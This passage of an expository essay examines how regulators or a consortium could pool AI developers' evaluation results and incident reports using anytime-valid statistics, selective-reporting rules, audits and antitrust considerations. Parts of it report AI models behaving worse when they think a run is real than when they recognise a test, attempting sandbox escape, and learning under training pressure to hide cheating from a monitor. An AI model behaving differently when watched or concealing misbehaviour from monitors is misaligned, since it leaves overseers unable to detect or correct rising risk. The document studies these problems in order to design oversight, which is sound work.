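If the share is still uncertain, the regulator can build a margin into the test. Jeong and colleagues did something similar when they tested against a moderately raised risk. A regulator that thinks the share could have risen by up to half would treat three reports a month as normal instead of two. Its false-alarm probability would stay below 5% as long as the share had risen by no more than half. But detecting a doubled risk would then take about 20 months instead of four, even with the best bet. Detecting a tripled risk would take just under three months, so the margin is practical only if the regulator is mainly worried about large rises.

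## Different test sets and changing models

Even if every developer reported everything on time, it might be misleading to combine their evaluation results into one total. Anthropic's tests have produced misbehaviour rates of 1.5%, for attempts to escape a sandbox, and about 80%, in the simulated break-in. Suppose one model had both rates. If its developer ran the first test 9,000 times and the second 1,000 times, the model would misbehave in about 9% of all runs. Swapping the numbers of runs would raise that to 72%, even though the model was the same.

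Developers also use different prompts, tools and graders (the people or programs that decide whether an answer counts as a failure). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that the capabilities of frontier systems depend on prompting, tools and context.

Running the same test on every company's models makes comparison easier, but the ranking can still depend on how answers are graded. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of their own safety tests on each other's public models. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often and gave more wrong answers. Counting wrong answers would therefore favour Claude, while penalising refusals would favour OpenAI's models. OpenAI cautioned that it was not aiming for exact comparisons, because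 each company had different access to the models and knew its own better.

### What a pooled estimate describes

Suppose four developers each compare a new model with its predecessor and report the change in the share of runs with misbehaviour. The changes are +8, +1, 0 and −1 percentage points, each with a standard error of one point. A meta-analysis can treat these numbers in three ways:

- A common-effect model, also called a fixed-effect model, assumes that the true change is the same at all four developers and that the differences are due to chance.
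- A fixed-effects model, in the plural, allows each developer its own true change. The pooled estimate is then an average for these four developers only.
- A random-effects model treats the four true changes as a sample from a wider population of possible changes, and estimates that population's average and spread.

All three estimate an average rise of two points here, but they don't attach the same uncertainty to it.

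| Quantity | 95% interval, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average, common-effect or fixed-effects model | 1.0 to 3.0 |
| The same, anytime-valid | 0.5 to 3.5 |
| Average, random-effects model | −4.5 to 8.5 |
| Change at a fifth developer | −17 to 21 |

A two-point rise describes none of the four developers, although the first interval looks precise. One developer has a serious problem and the other three have roughly none. *The Sequential Nature of Science* (2025) points out that in a fixed-effects analysis every new study increases certainty, however surprising its result. The random-effects interval is wider because it accounts for the differences between developers' results.

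The last row is a prediction interval, which estimates where the next developer's true change would fall. Regulators often want to know this, but four results are very few to base it on. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (Kronthaler and Held, 2025) reports simulations in which the proposed interval usually reaches its stated 95% coverage with more than three studies. Even an interval with correct coverage can be too wide to use, as it is here.

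With two developers, a random-effects analysis can be almost useless. *Edgington's Combination Method for Two-Study Meta-Analysis* (2026) compared methods on 1,226 meta-analyses. A standard random-effects method, Hartung-Knapp, gave an interval narrower than both studies' own intervals in only 2.1% of them. A less cautious random-effects method did so in most cases, but it is more likely to understate uncertainty when there are few studies.

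### Why the global null survives

Testing the global null, that the risk has risen at none of the developers, is easier than estimating the average. If the null is true, every developer's score averages at most 1, and so does the product of independent scores. This holds even if one developer tests hacking and another tests deception, or if their tests differ in difficulty. *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) makes the same point about trials in different hospitals or countries, where the treatment's effect may vary. Each developer can also bet on a different size of rise.

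Suppose the regulator in the example bets on a three-point rise at every developer. Under the usual normal approximation, the product of the four scores is about 400, far above the threshold of 20. The random-effects interval for the same data includes zero, so a regulator that waited for it to exclude zero would miss an almost certainly real eight-point rise at one developer.

This works only if each developer has its own baseline. If the regulator assumed the same previous rate for every test, a developer whose test provokes more misbehaviour would eventually trigger a false alarm. Developers can avoid a shared baseline by each running their old and new models side by side and comparing the results. *Safe Sequential Testing and Effect Estimation in Stratified Count Data* (2023) provides e-processes for this kind of comparison. Its method divides the data into strata, which could be developers,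 and can use results in one stratum to inform the bets in another.

Ter Schure and Grünwald prefer the global null to random effects for monitoring. They argue that a random-effects analysis may need many small trials to estimate how much the trials differ, and that a large new trial changes its result less. They also find its null hypothesis strange, because if the average effect is zero but the trials differ, the treatment's benefits in some trials must exactly cancel its harms in others.

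That last argument is weaker for AI. New models can easily be safer at one developer and more dangerous at another, and a government might reasonably ask whether models are getting worse on average. Random effects also suit decisions about developers outside the pool, such as whether to require a new safeguard across the industry. But an early warning doesn't require an answer to either question. If one developer's models have become much more dangerous, the regulator should hear about it even if the other three have improved.

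An alarm against the global null does not give the regulator an estimate of how large the rise is. An anytime-valid interval for random-effects meta-analysis would, but nobody seems to have published one yet. Ter Schure and Grünwald called developing one a major goal for future work in 2021, and again in the June 2025 version of their paper. The 2026 paper by ter Schure and colleagues uses an interval for a fixed-effects average. The methods in *Sequential methods for random-effects meta-analysis* allow for differences between studies but are not anytime-valid. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) comes closer, with intervals for data that fall into related groups. Developers could be the groups, although methods of this kind usually work best with many more than four.

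Until such a method exists, the regulator can publish a separate anytime-valid interval for each developer. To keep the chance that any of the four intervals is ever wrong to 5%, the regulator limits the chance for each to 1.25%, which widens each interval from about 3.0 to 3.5 standard errors on each side. In the example, these intervals describe the situation much better than any average does, since the first developer's runs from 4.5 to 11.5 points and the other three all include zero.

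### Multiplying or averaging the scores

Low scores at other developers can offset a high one. Suppose three developers have scores of 80, 0.1 and 1. Their product is 8, below the threshold of 20, but their average is 27, above it. Both are valid e-values if the developers' data are independent, so the regulator must choose one before seeing the results.

Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, show when the average is best and when the product is. If the scores may depend on each other in any way, the average is essentially the only useful choice among methods that treat all scores alike, because whenever another such method gives a result above 1, the average is at least as high. If the scores are independent and none is below 1, no valid method gives a higher result than the product. They also describe methods in between, such as multiplying the scores in every possible pair and averaging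 the results. In the example, this gives 29, slightly more than the plain average, but the pairwise method also requires independence.

Averaging weakens the combined evidence when each score contributes only a little. In the BCG vaccine project, the product of the seven scores was 0.047, fairly strong evidence against a 20% benefit, but their average is 0.96, which is hardly evidence of anything.

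The same trade-off appears with the four developers who each average half an incident a month. If only one developer's rate doubles, the pooled score tends to halve every two to three months, because the other three developers' scores shrink faster than the affected developer's score grows. The next table shows approximate average delays with a threshold of 20.

| How the regulator combines the scores | Rate doubles at all four | Rate doubles at one |
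|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 4.2 months | About a one in four chance of ever raising an alarm |
| Average | About 9 months | At most about 24 months |
| Put half the stake on each method | At most about 5 months | At most about 28 months |

Splitting the stake seems the best choice for a regulator that doesn't know which kind of rise to expect. It delays the warning by less than a month if all four rates rise and by about four months if only one does. But two years is a long time to wait for a warning about a single developer, and no way of combining the scores can avoid this, because the other three developers' results contain no information about the fourth. That developer's own evaluations, which can produce hundreds of results in a day, are a better source of warning.

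Dependence between developers is another reason to average their scores rather than multiply them. Suppose all four test their models on the same new batch of tasks, and the batch is unusually hard. All four scores then rise together, and multiplying them counts the same bad luck four times. The average remains valid if the regulator looks once, but if the regulator looks repeatedly, each bet must also be fair given what the other developers have already reported.

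### Comparing each model with its predecessor

A developer can avoid most differences between test sets by giving the new model and its predecessor the same items, with the same prompts, tools and grader. Items on which both models do equally well or badly don't show the direction of change, so the regulator counts only the items on which one model does better than the other. If the new model is no more dangerous, its answers to those items should be as likely to be better as worse.

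Suppose 40 answers change and 28 of them are worse. The regulator bets that two thirds of changes are for the worse. Each worse answer then multiplies the score by (2/3)/(1/2), or 4/3, and each better one multiplies it by (1/3)/(1/2), or 2/3. The score is

(4/3)^28 × (2/3)^12 ≈ 24,

which is enough for an alarm. An ordinary one-sided test of the same data gives a p-value of about 0.008. If two thirds of changes really are for the worse, the score needs about 53 changed answers on average to reach 20.

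Under the null hypothesis, a changed answer is as likely to be better as worse, whether the old model failed 2% of the items or 40%, so we can combine results from developers with very different tests. If 9 of a second developer's 12 changed answers are worse, its score is about 3.9, and multiplying that by the first developer's score gives about 96.

The calculation assumes that changed answers are independent, so that knowing how earlier answers changed doesn't help to predict the next. Test sets often break this assumption because they contain several versions of the same task. In the extreme case, the 40 changed answers are 20 pairs of near-duplicates, and both answers in a pair always change in the same direction. Only 20 changes are then independent, 14 of them for the worse, and the correct score is 4.9 instead of 24. A developer can avoid this error by grouping related items and counting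 each group once.

### What happens when developers reuse a test set

Reusing a fixed test set can also make a new model look less safe than its predecessor when it isn't. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, and every version of a model has a 10% chance of failing each one. Before a release, the developer tests about 30 equally safe candidates and picks the one with the fewest failures. That candidate will typically have about 80, just by chance. Its successor is equally safe but wasn't picked for a low failure count, so the developer should expect it to have 100 failures.

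When the developer compares the two models, about 92 answers will be worse and 72 better, so the chance that a differing answer is worse is 56%, not 50%, although nothing has changed. The chance of a false alarm rises from about 5% to more than 25%.

If each model's failures vary randomly from run to run, the developer can solve this by rerunning the old model alongside the new one. If the old model reliably passes those items, a rerun will give the same flattering result, and both models need new items. Fresh items also help with contamination, which happens when test items or their answers get into a model's training data. Suppose the old model failed 100 of 1,000 items. The new model has seen 300 of them in training and passes them all, but fails 13% of the other 700. It looks safer because it has only 91 failures, although the failure rate on unfamiliar items has risen from 10% to 13%.

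Running both models on fresh items therefore protects against luck, reuse and contamination, as long as the developer has kept the old model. It roughly doubles the cost of each test. This year's failure rate is also no longer directly comparable with last year's, but the regulator doesn't need that comparison because it can multiply together the scores from successive releases.

Fresh items do not help if the test is saturated, meaning that models already score close to the maximum. If a model solves 98 of 100 hacking tasks, its successor can improve on only two. Even if it solves both, a bet on improvement grows to just 1.8. An alarm needs at least 11 changed answers, all in the same direction. Before a test saturates, developers have to replace it with a harder one, and run both for a while so that monitoring has no gap.

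It is harder to correct for models recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs it takes to be real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20% of its test runs, its measured rate is 8%. Its successor misbehaves in 12% of the runs it takes to be real but recognises half of its test runs, so its measured rate is 6%. The danger has risen by a fifth, but the measured rate has fallen by a quarter. A change in the reporting share causes the same error.

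Test results can also exaggerate the danger, because a model that believes an environment is simulated may do things there that it would not do elsewhere. Such behaviour may still point to a real risk, since a model can also mistake a real environment for a simulation. The paired comparison does not protect against either error, because the two models may differ in how often they recognise a test. The regulator would need other evidence, such as the rate of real incidents.

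### Models that change during monitoring

Real incidents come from the mix of models in use, which keeps changing. Suppose a developer introduces a model with twice the incident rate of the old one, and a quarter of all use moves to it in the first months. The developer's overall rate rises by only 25%, so a score that bets on a doubling would tend to shrink, even though the new model does have twice the old one's rate.

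If each report states the model version and the developer reports exposure by version, the regulator can start a separate bet for the new model and compare its incidents with the number the old model would have caused in the same amount of use. There will still be few incidents in the first months, but the new model's score will tend to rise from the start.

A monitor can have worse problems if the system it watches learns from the same data. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, studied this with forecasting models rather than chatbots or agents. They used three existing models to forecast five public data streams, including weather, electricity use and road traffic. A small additional program kept learning from recent errors and correcting the forecasts. An anytime-valid monitor tracked the size of the errors and raised an alarm when its score reached 20.

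The monitor's guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the error scores is equally probable. A series of large errors on a stormy weekend breaks this condition. Han and Qu ran each of three versions of the setup three times on every combination of model and stream, for a total of 135 runs, all on untampered data. If the errors had been exchangeable, at most about seven runs should have had an alarm. All 135 did, with between 18 and 1,340 alarms each.

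Some of these alarms may have been correct, since real weather and traffic do change, but two control experiments show that the system's own learning was enough to cause false alarms. When Han and Qu gave the monitor artificial exchangeable scores, at most one run in 60 had an alarm. When they ran the whole system on artificial data whose underlying pattern didn't change, all 60 runs had alarms, usually more than 30 each.

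Switching to e-detectors, the method for detecting a rise that begins at an unknown time, didn't help. They raised alarms in all 135 runs, even with a threshold of 100,000. The alarms also did damage because each one made the correcting program adapt more aggressively. In one episode on the weather stream, this made the forecast error about 12 times as large as without the monitor.

A follow-up study, *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), identified overlapping outcomes as one cause. Each forecast covered 96 time steps and the system made a new one at every step, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 outcomes. In a simulation where nothing changed and the program did not learn, scores based on overlapping outcomes crossed the threshold in 58 or 59 of 60 runs, compared with 2 or 3 for scores based on separate outcomes. Using only every 96th forecast restored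 the guarantee in that simulation. On the real streams, it reduced the share of runs with an alarm from about two thirds to about 4%, although the guarantee is not proven there.

Neither study involved AI incidents, but a regulator could easily make the same mistake. If it updated its score every week with the total for the past 13 weeks, it would count each incident 13 times. Each update should add only that week's new incidents. Repeating the same test items every week and treating the answers as new evidence would be a similar error.

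Han, Li and colleagues also found that learning can hide a lasting change in the data. After a sustained shift, the correcting program adapted within 96 steps and its errors returned to normal, while the errors of the original, uncorrected model stayed high. Similarly, an AI developer that keeps adjusting a model until it passes a safety test might hide a growing problem. Keeping an unadjusted copy for comparison would make the problem easier to notice.

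Han and Qu recommend that anyone who relies on an anytime-valid monitor first run it on data where nothing has changed and publish the number of alarms. AI developers can readily do this for evaluations by freezing one model, testing it on the planned schedule as though it were a series of new releases, and repeating the process 60 times. With a 5% limit on false alarms, at most about three of the 60 series should produce an alarm. If 20 do, the developer needs to fix the test items, the grader or the way it counts results before using the monitor.

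## Developers that withhold results, and what a consortium or a regulator could require

A developer withholds results strategically when it sees a result and then decides not to submit it, or to submit it late. For example, a developer could test a frozen model in 60 series, get false alarms in 20 of them and submit only the other 40. The monitor would look well calibrated, and no analysis of those 40 series would reveal the omission.

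### Stopping early and selecting results

Anytime-valid statistics do protect against a developer that chooses strategically when to stop testing. Suppose each batch of test runs multiplies a running score by 1.5 if it looks alarming and by 0.5 if it looks reassuring, and that the two outcomes are equally likely if the risk hasn't risen. In that case, each batch leaves the score unchanged on average, so the usual limit on false alarms holds whenever the developer stops.

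However, a developer can avoid a justified alarm by stopping its tests early. Seven alarming batches in a row bring the score to 17.1, and an eighth would take it to 25.6, past the threshold of 20. If the developer stops testing after the seventh, there is no alarm, even if the risk has risen.

Selecting which finished batches to submit breaks the guarantee. If a developer whose risk hasn't changed sends only alarming batches, each batch has an even chance of multiplying the score by 1.5 or leaving it unchanged, so the expected score grows by 25% per batch. After ten batches it is 1.25^10, or about 9, when it should be 1. Eight alarming batches trigger an alarm, and the developer will get eight in about 16 batches.

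The next table compares this with other choices. A real rise here means that three batches in four are alarming.

| What the developer sends | If the risk hasn't risen | If the risk has risen |
|---|---|---|
| Every batch | At most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm | Alarm after about 23 batches |
| Only alarming batches | False alarm after about 16 batches | Alarm after about 11 batches |
| Only reassuring batches | No alarm | No alarm |

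The incident laws require companies to report incidents but not exposure figures, so a company can comply by sending only bad news.

Companies have a stronger motive to report only good results. Hiding bad results keeps false alarms rare but makes the monitor useless, and a developer needn't hide many to do so. If the risk has risen and the developer hides one alarming batch in five, the wait for an alarm grows from 23 batches to about 43. If it hides half of them, the score tends to shrink, and an alarm becomes unlikely however long the monitoring lasts.

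A developer that sends only its reassuring batches also delays the pool's warning about the others. Suppose the risk has risen at four developers and each completes one batch a week. If all four report every batch, the product of their scores reaches 20 in just under six weeks. If one sends only its reassuring batches, this takes about 14 weeks. If that developer sends nothing, it takes less than eight weeks, so selective reporting can delay a warning more than not reporting.

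### Reasons to hold results back

The argument that developers will withhold results rests on several premises, and some are stronger than others.

A company has a financial reason to hide a bad result if disclosing it would cost more than the expected loss from hiding it. As an invented example, suppose disclosure would cost a company $50 million in lost sales and extra scrutiny, and getting caught hiding the result would cost the same $50 million plus a $10 million fine. Hiding it then pays unless the chance of getting caught is above 50/60, or 83%. A $450 million fine would lower that threshold to 10%. A small fine therefore does little to deter hiding when disclosure is expensive.

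Publicity can be expensive, but a company that hides an incident may still have to pay to deal with it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused training and postponed its largest planned training run, at a cost it called significant, according to *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026). That was largely the cost of dealing with the problem.

A company may also fear that reporting will help its competitors. If only one developer reports its break-ins, customers may conclude that its models are the dangerous ones. Companies have less reason to fear this if the pool publishes only totals, since nobody outside can tell whose incidents they were.

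Finally, a developer may be able to tell when its next report would set off the alarm. An alarming batch that raises the pooled score from 2 to 3 has no immediate effect, but the same batch would raise a score of 14 to 21 and set off the alarm. The developer is therefore most tempted to delay a report when that report would trigger the alarm. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) study a similar problem in drug approval, modeling how a company's decisions about taking part and reporting change with the p-value that the regulator demands.

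It is unclear how often AI developers act on these incentives. Anthropic searched its own records in July 2026 and published what it found, which a company determined to hide incidents would not do. But OpenAI confirmed the hijacking of the German wiki only after reporters asked. The clearest case of private testing concerns capabilities. Hochberg notes that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, before releasing Llama 4. If a company tests 27 equally good variants and publishes only the best result, that result will typically be about two standard errors too high by luck alone.

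### When silence counts as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that companies with good news will disclose it, and that this forces nearly everyone else to disclose too. Suppose developers are equally likely to have any number of incidents from 0 to 100. If nobody reports, outsiders assume an average of 50, so every developer with fewer than 50 gains by reporting. The silent ones then have between 50 and 100, so outsiders assume an average of 75. Developers with fewer than 75 now gain by reporting, and this repeats until only the worst stay silent.

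The argument assumes that reporting does a developer no harm. If the process worked for AI, a regulator would hardly need to require anything. But if reporting damages a developer as much as ten extra incidents would, the process stops early, and developers with more than 80 incidents stay silent.

It also assumes that outsiders know the developer has a result to disclose. This is often false for AI, since companies have discovered incidents months after they happened. Suppose half of all developers haven't searched their records and so have no number to report. Outsiders can't tell them apart from developers that are withholding a number, and will assume that any silent developer has about 59 incidents. A developer with more than 59 therefore looks better if it stays silent. A developer that expects bad results also has a reason not to search its records.

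The reports must also be checkable, or a developer with 90 incidents could claim to have 10. And outsiders must treat a missing report as a bad sign. A regulator can write that assumption into its rules, but customers may never notice that a report is missing.

### Registering tests and counting what is missing

A regulator can't notice a missing result unless it knows that the test took place. It could require developers to register each evaluation before running it and to list the model version, the test items, the grader, the number of runs and the date. Ter Schure and Grünwald write that choosing trials before anyone knows their results, as the BCG project did, serves the same purpose in medicine.

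Registration prevents false alarms caused by selectively reporting bad results and missed alarms caused by selectively reporting good ones, as long as somebody follows up on missing results. Its main weakness is that a developer can rehearse, repeating each test in private until a batch looks reassuring, and only then registering that batch and submitting it as new. If a model produces alarming batches three times in four, this takes four attempts on average and makes testing four times as expensive, which a rich company might accept. Rehearsals would be harder to hide if the testing software registered every run automatically.

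For incidents, the equivalent is a regular report that a developer must file even when it has no incidents to report. Suppose the four developers in the worked example, which average half an incident a month each, report only in months when an incident happens, and the regulator counts expected incidents only for those months. The quiet months that should lower the pooled score are then left out, and it reaches 20 after five or six months even though the incident rate hasn't changed. Requiring developers to report months with zero incidents, along with exposure figures, removes this error.

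A developer can still lie in a zero report, which states that it has nothing to report. But to hide a result, someone at the company would have to sign a specific false statement, and the company could not later use the excuse that it had never looked.

The regulator also needs a rule for batches that developers register but never submit. The simplest rule is to count each missing batch as alarming. A developer then gains nothing by withholding an alarming batch, because its score is the same as if it had submitted it.

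This rule punishes honest accidents, however. If a developer loses 5% of its batches at random because of technical faults, the limit on its false-alarm probability rises from 5% to about 9%. The regulator can restore the guarantee by allowing for these losses in advance. It multiplies the factor of every submitted batch by 0.975 and counts each missing batch as 1.475. If the risk hasn't risen and 5% of batches go missing, the average factor is

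0.95 × 0.975 + 0.05 × 1.475 = 1,

so the bet is fair again. After a real rise, an honest developer that loses nothing triggers an alarm in about 28 batches instead of 23. A developer that hides every alarming batch triggers one in about 27. Five extra batches seem a reasonable price for making concealment pointless. The guarantee does require that accidents have nothing to do with the results, which may be wrong if, for example, tests that go well are more likely to crash before they finish.

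### Safe harbours, audits and whistleblowers

Developers will hide fewer results if disclosing them carries less legal risk, which is the aim of the safe harbours that GovAI recommends. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith.

In the invented example, suppose a safe harbour cuts the cost of disclosure from $50 million to $5 million, while the fine for hiding results stays at $10 million. Hiding is then cheaper than disclosing only if the chance of getting caught is below 5/15, or 33%, down from 83%. This should reduce missed alarms. But a successful safe harbour also raises the share of incidents that get reported, which can look like a rise in risk. The regulator should introduce it before measuring the baseline rate of reported incidents, or measure the baseline again afterwards.

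Audits raise the chance of catching a developer that withholds results. Suppose a developer runs 200 batches a year and hides ten. If an auditor picks 20 batches at random from the company's computing logs and checks whether the regulator received them, the chance of finding at least one hidden batch is 66%. That is below the 83% needed to deter a company without the safe harbour, but it is enough with the safe harbour. A company that hides only one batch has a 10% chance of getting caught, so audits work best against repeated concealment.

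Six companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026 (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. They have also promised minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January 2027 and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. But the promises are voluntary and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). None of the commitments involves combining data from several companies. A pool would benefit if the auditors also had to compare computing logs with the register of planned tests and report missing batches directly to whoever runs the pool. It would also help if the companies didn't choose and pay their own auditors.

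Auditors need records to check. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to keep documents about serious incidents for at least five years, according to the Future of Life Institute. That requirement doesn't cover a run the developer never classified as an incident, so a pool would need its own rule for keeping transcripts.

Whistleblowers can reveal things that no log contains, such as an order to rerun tests until the results look better. Their tips should reduce missed alarms, but a regulator shouldn't add them directly to the score. People report suspected concealment, not full disclosure, so adding tips would bias the score toward bad news and raise the false-alarm rate. A regulator should instead use tips to decide what to audit, then add all the results the audit finds, including the reassuring ones.

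A company can also submit misleading data without anyone there hiding anything, because its models may hide their own misbehaviour. Hochberg's paper is about this problem, so its main result applies to models and not to companies. Developers can train a model to behave better by withholding the reward whenever a monitor catches it cheating. In Hochberg's mathematical model, this makes concealed cheating pay more than open cheating if

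d_O − d_K > c,

where d_O and d_K are the probabilities that the monitor detects open and concealed cheating, and c is the cost of concealment. In one simulation, the share of runs flagged by the training monitor falls about tenfold, while an independent monitor flags six times as many. A pool that received only the training monitor's counts would record a large improvement, part of which wasn't real.

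Hochberg hasn't tested these conditions on real language-model training. In 266 published training runs that he reanalysed, serious failures were less common when the penalties were higher. Still, comparing two monitors is a precaution that takes little effort, as long as the developer keeps one of them out of training and model selection. He also found that rewarding a model for honestly reporting that it can't solve a task can make concealment less attractive. A safe harbour might do the same for a company.

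### Making developers prove that a model is safe

A regulator could remove much of the incentive to withhold results by reversing the null hypothesis. It could assume that a new model's risk exceeds some limit, rather than that the risk hasn't risen, and allow release only once there is enough evidence against that assumption. A developer that sends nothing would then keep a score of 1 and couldn't release the model.

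This is how drug approval works, and a regulator has to consider how much money is at stake. Suppose a trial costs $10 million, approval is worth $1 billion, and a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing. A company with a useless drug would earn $25 million on average from a $10 million trial, so it has a reason to run the trial. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) warns that companies can exploit a regulator that ignores this profit motive.

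*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends this work to companies that can stop testing whenever they like. A company pays a fee to enter, runs tests and gets a reward that depends on the evidence when it stops. The paper proves that a company with a bad product can't expect to profit, whatever its stopping rule, if and only if the reward divided by the fee is an e-process. In the simplest version, the company gets a fixed reward once its evidence score reaches a threshold. A bad product reaches a score of 20 at most 5% of the time, so a $10 million fee deters bad products if the reward is worth up to $200 million. If releasing an AI model is worth $5 billion, the same fee requires a threshold of 500.

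The result assumes that data from every round enter the calculation, so it covers developers that choose when to stop testing but not those that choose which results to report. Selective reporting is more dangerous when the null hypothesis is reversed, so that a model is presumed unsafe until the evidence shows otherwise. A developer that drops its bad batches would then increase the evidence of safety by 25% per batch on average, and an unsafe model would pass after about 16 batches. This approach therefore also depends on registration and audits. It works only for decisions that a regulator controls, such as permission to release a model, because nobody can make a developer prove in advance that an incident such as a break-in won't happen.

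### Consortium or regulator

Either a consortium of developers or a government regulator could run the pool. The table shows the main differences.

| | Consortium | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsion | Companies join by choice and can leave | Can require reports and punish false ones, if the law allows it |
| Confidentiality | Competitors may learn about each other's failures and usage | Competitors learn less, but companies may fear prosecution or leaks |
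| Trust | Members may be franker with each other, but outsiders have reason to doubt an all-clear | Outsiders may trust the result more, but companies may report only what the law demands |
| Speed | Can change its rules without a new law, once the members agree | Slow to set up, but doesn't need every company's agreement |

Requiring companies to take part matters most, because those with the worst results have the most reason to stay out. A consortium also has to decide whether a member that leaves can withdraw its old data. If the pooled score is 15 and one company's results account for a factor of 10, withdrawing them would cut the score to 1.5. If the old data have to stay, the company only stops adding new results, which the false-alarm guarantee covers.

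A consortium might still be quicker to set up for near misses, which most laws don't cover. The Frontier Model Forum's members already exchange some safety information, although the agreement to do so took about a year. A consortium can also work across borders, while each regulator has power only over companies that do business in its territory.

A middle option is to send the reports to a body without enforcement powers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries and treats the choice between a regulatory and a non-regulatory agency as a main design question. In US aviation, pilots and others can report near misses confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. For AI, such a body could run the pool and handle near misses confidentially, while a regulator required every developer to send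 that body regular reports. This seems the best arrangement, because neither a voluntary consortium nor a regulator that developers fear is likely to get complete data alone. But as Hochberg points out, no existing body seems to have both the access and the mandate for this, so it would probably need new legislation.

### Sending scores instead of data

Developers that don't want to share their data could each calculate an e-value and send only that number. The pool would multiply or average the numbers as usual. If every developer follows the rules, the false-alarm guarantee is the same as with the full data.

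Sending only a score keeps transcripts, customers' names and technical details private, but it may not hide the number of incidents. In the four-developer example, the score is 2^N × exp(−L), where N is the developer's number of incidents and L is the number expected at the old rate. If L is 1, a developer sends 0.37 for no incidents, 0.74 for one and 1.47 for two. Anyone who knows the formula and L can work out N.

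A bigger problem is that developers can easily understate their e-values. A developer using only its own data needs about 15.5 months to detect a doubling of its incident rate. If it overstates its usage by 20%, its expected incident count also rises by 20%, and detection takes about 32 months. Nobody who sees only the e-value could notice the overstatement. If the developer had to report incident counts and usage separately, an auditor could check the usage figure against billing records.

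A developer could also calculate several legitimate e-values, using different definitions of an incident or different sizes of bet, and send the lowest. This doesn't make false alarms more likely, since the lowest of several e-values is still an e-value, but it hides real rises. Sending the highest would make real rises easier to detect but could cause more false alarms.

To prevent this, the pool could prescribe the formula and the software, and require each developer to submit a cryptographic fingerprint of its raw data along with the score. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the data, but it would change if the data were later altered. An auditor could then recalculate the score from the original records. Without such checks, sharing e-values is suitable only for developers that already trust one another.

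### Antitrust

Competitors that share data and act on it together may break antitrust law, which forbids companies from agreeing not to compete. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the case centres on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with him. The subscribers argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

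As reported, the lawsuit challenges an alleged agreement to slow down, not the sharing of safety data. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. The case therefore threatens what developers do after an alarm more than the pool itself. An agreement among consortium members to pause training together whenever the score reached 20 would look much like the one the plaintiffs allege. Sending the alarm to a regulator, or having each company decide separately how to respond, would be legally safer.

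Exposure figures may still be a problem because they show how much customers use each company's products, which competitors would want to know. A neutral body could collect these figures and give the companies only the pooled result.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said companies didn't need to wait for one. An exemption seems unlikely. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to it, and the Trump administration has called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for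 anticompetitive standards.

Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, think guidance is not enough and support a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. Without waiting for Congress, a consortium could describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. A plan that shares incident counts through a neutral body and does not cover prices or release dates should be much easier to defend than a joint slowdown.

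### What to fix before the first look

Ter Schure and colleagues note that even with anytime-valid methods, analysts have to fix the permitted error rate in advance and should have a smallest effect of interest in mind. A pool of competing AI companies needs more rules, because companies could use any choice left open to influence the result.

Whoever runs the pool has to decide what counts as an incident, when to count related failures as one, how to measure exposure, and how to handle late, corrected and missing reports. If analysts try three definitions and use whichever gives the highest score, the limit on false alarms rises from 5% to as much as 15%. The pool can't rely on companies to supply a shared definition, because in 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

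The regulator needs to choose an alternative hypothesis, which is the size of the rise it bets on, or a mix of sizes. It also needs to choose whether to multiply or average the developers' scores.

**The threshold.** Arguments about whether 20 is high enough should take place before anyone knows that the score is 19.

A developer that can follow the pooled score knows when its report would trigger an alarm, and may be tempted to withhold it. Hiding the score from developers until there is an alarm removes that temptation, but it also keeps them from reacting to a lower score, such as 15, that might be a useful early sign. A reasonable compromise is to show the running score to the regulator and an independent statistician, and to publish it after a delay of several months.

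If the first alarm leads straight to a halt in training, developers have a strong reason to prevent that alarm. A milder first response would be better. For example, a score of 20 could trigger an audit at every developer, and a score of 400, which is much less likely to be a false alarm, could lead the regulator to consider restrictions. If the rate doubles at all four developers from the first day, as in the worked example, the pooled score would reach 20 after about four months and 400 after about eight. Auditors would then have about four months to find out whether the rise is real before the regulator has to decide on restrictions.
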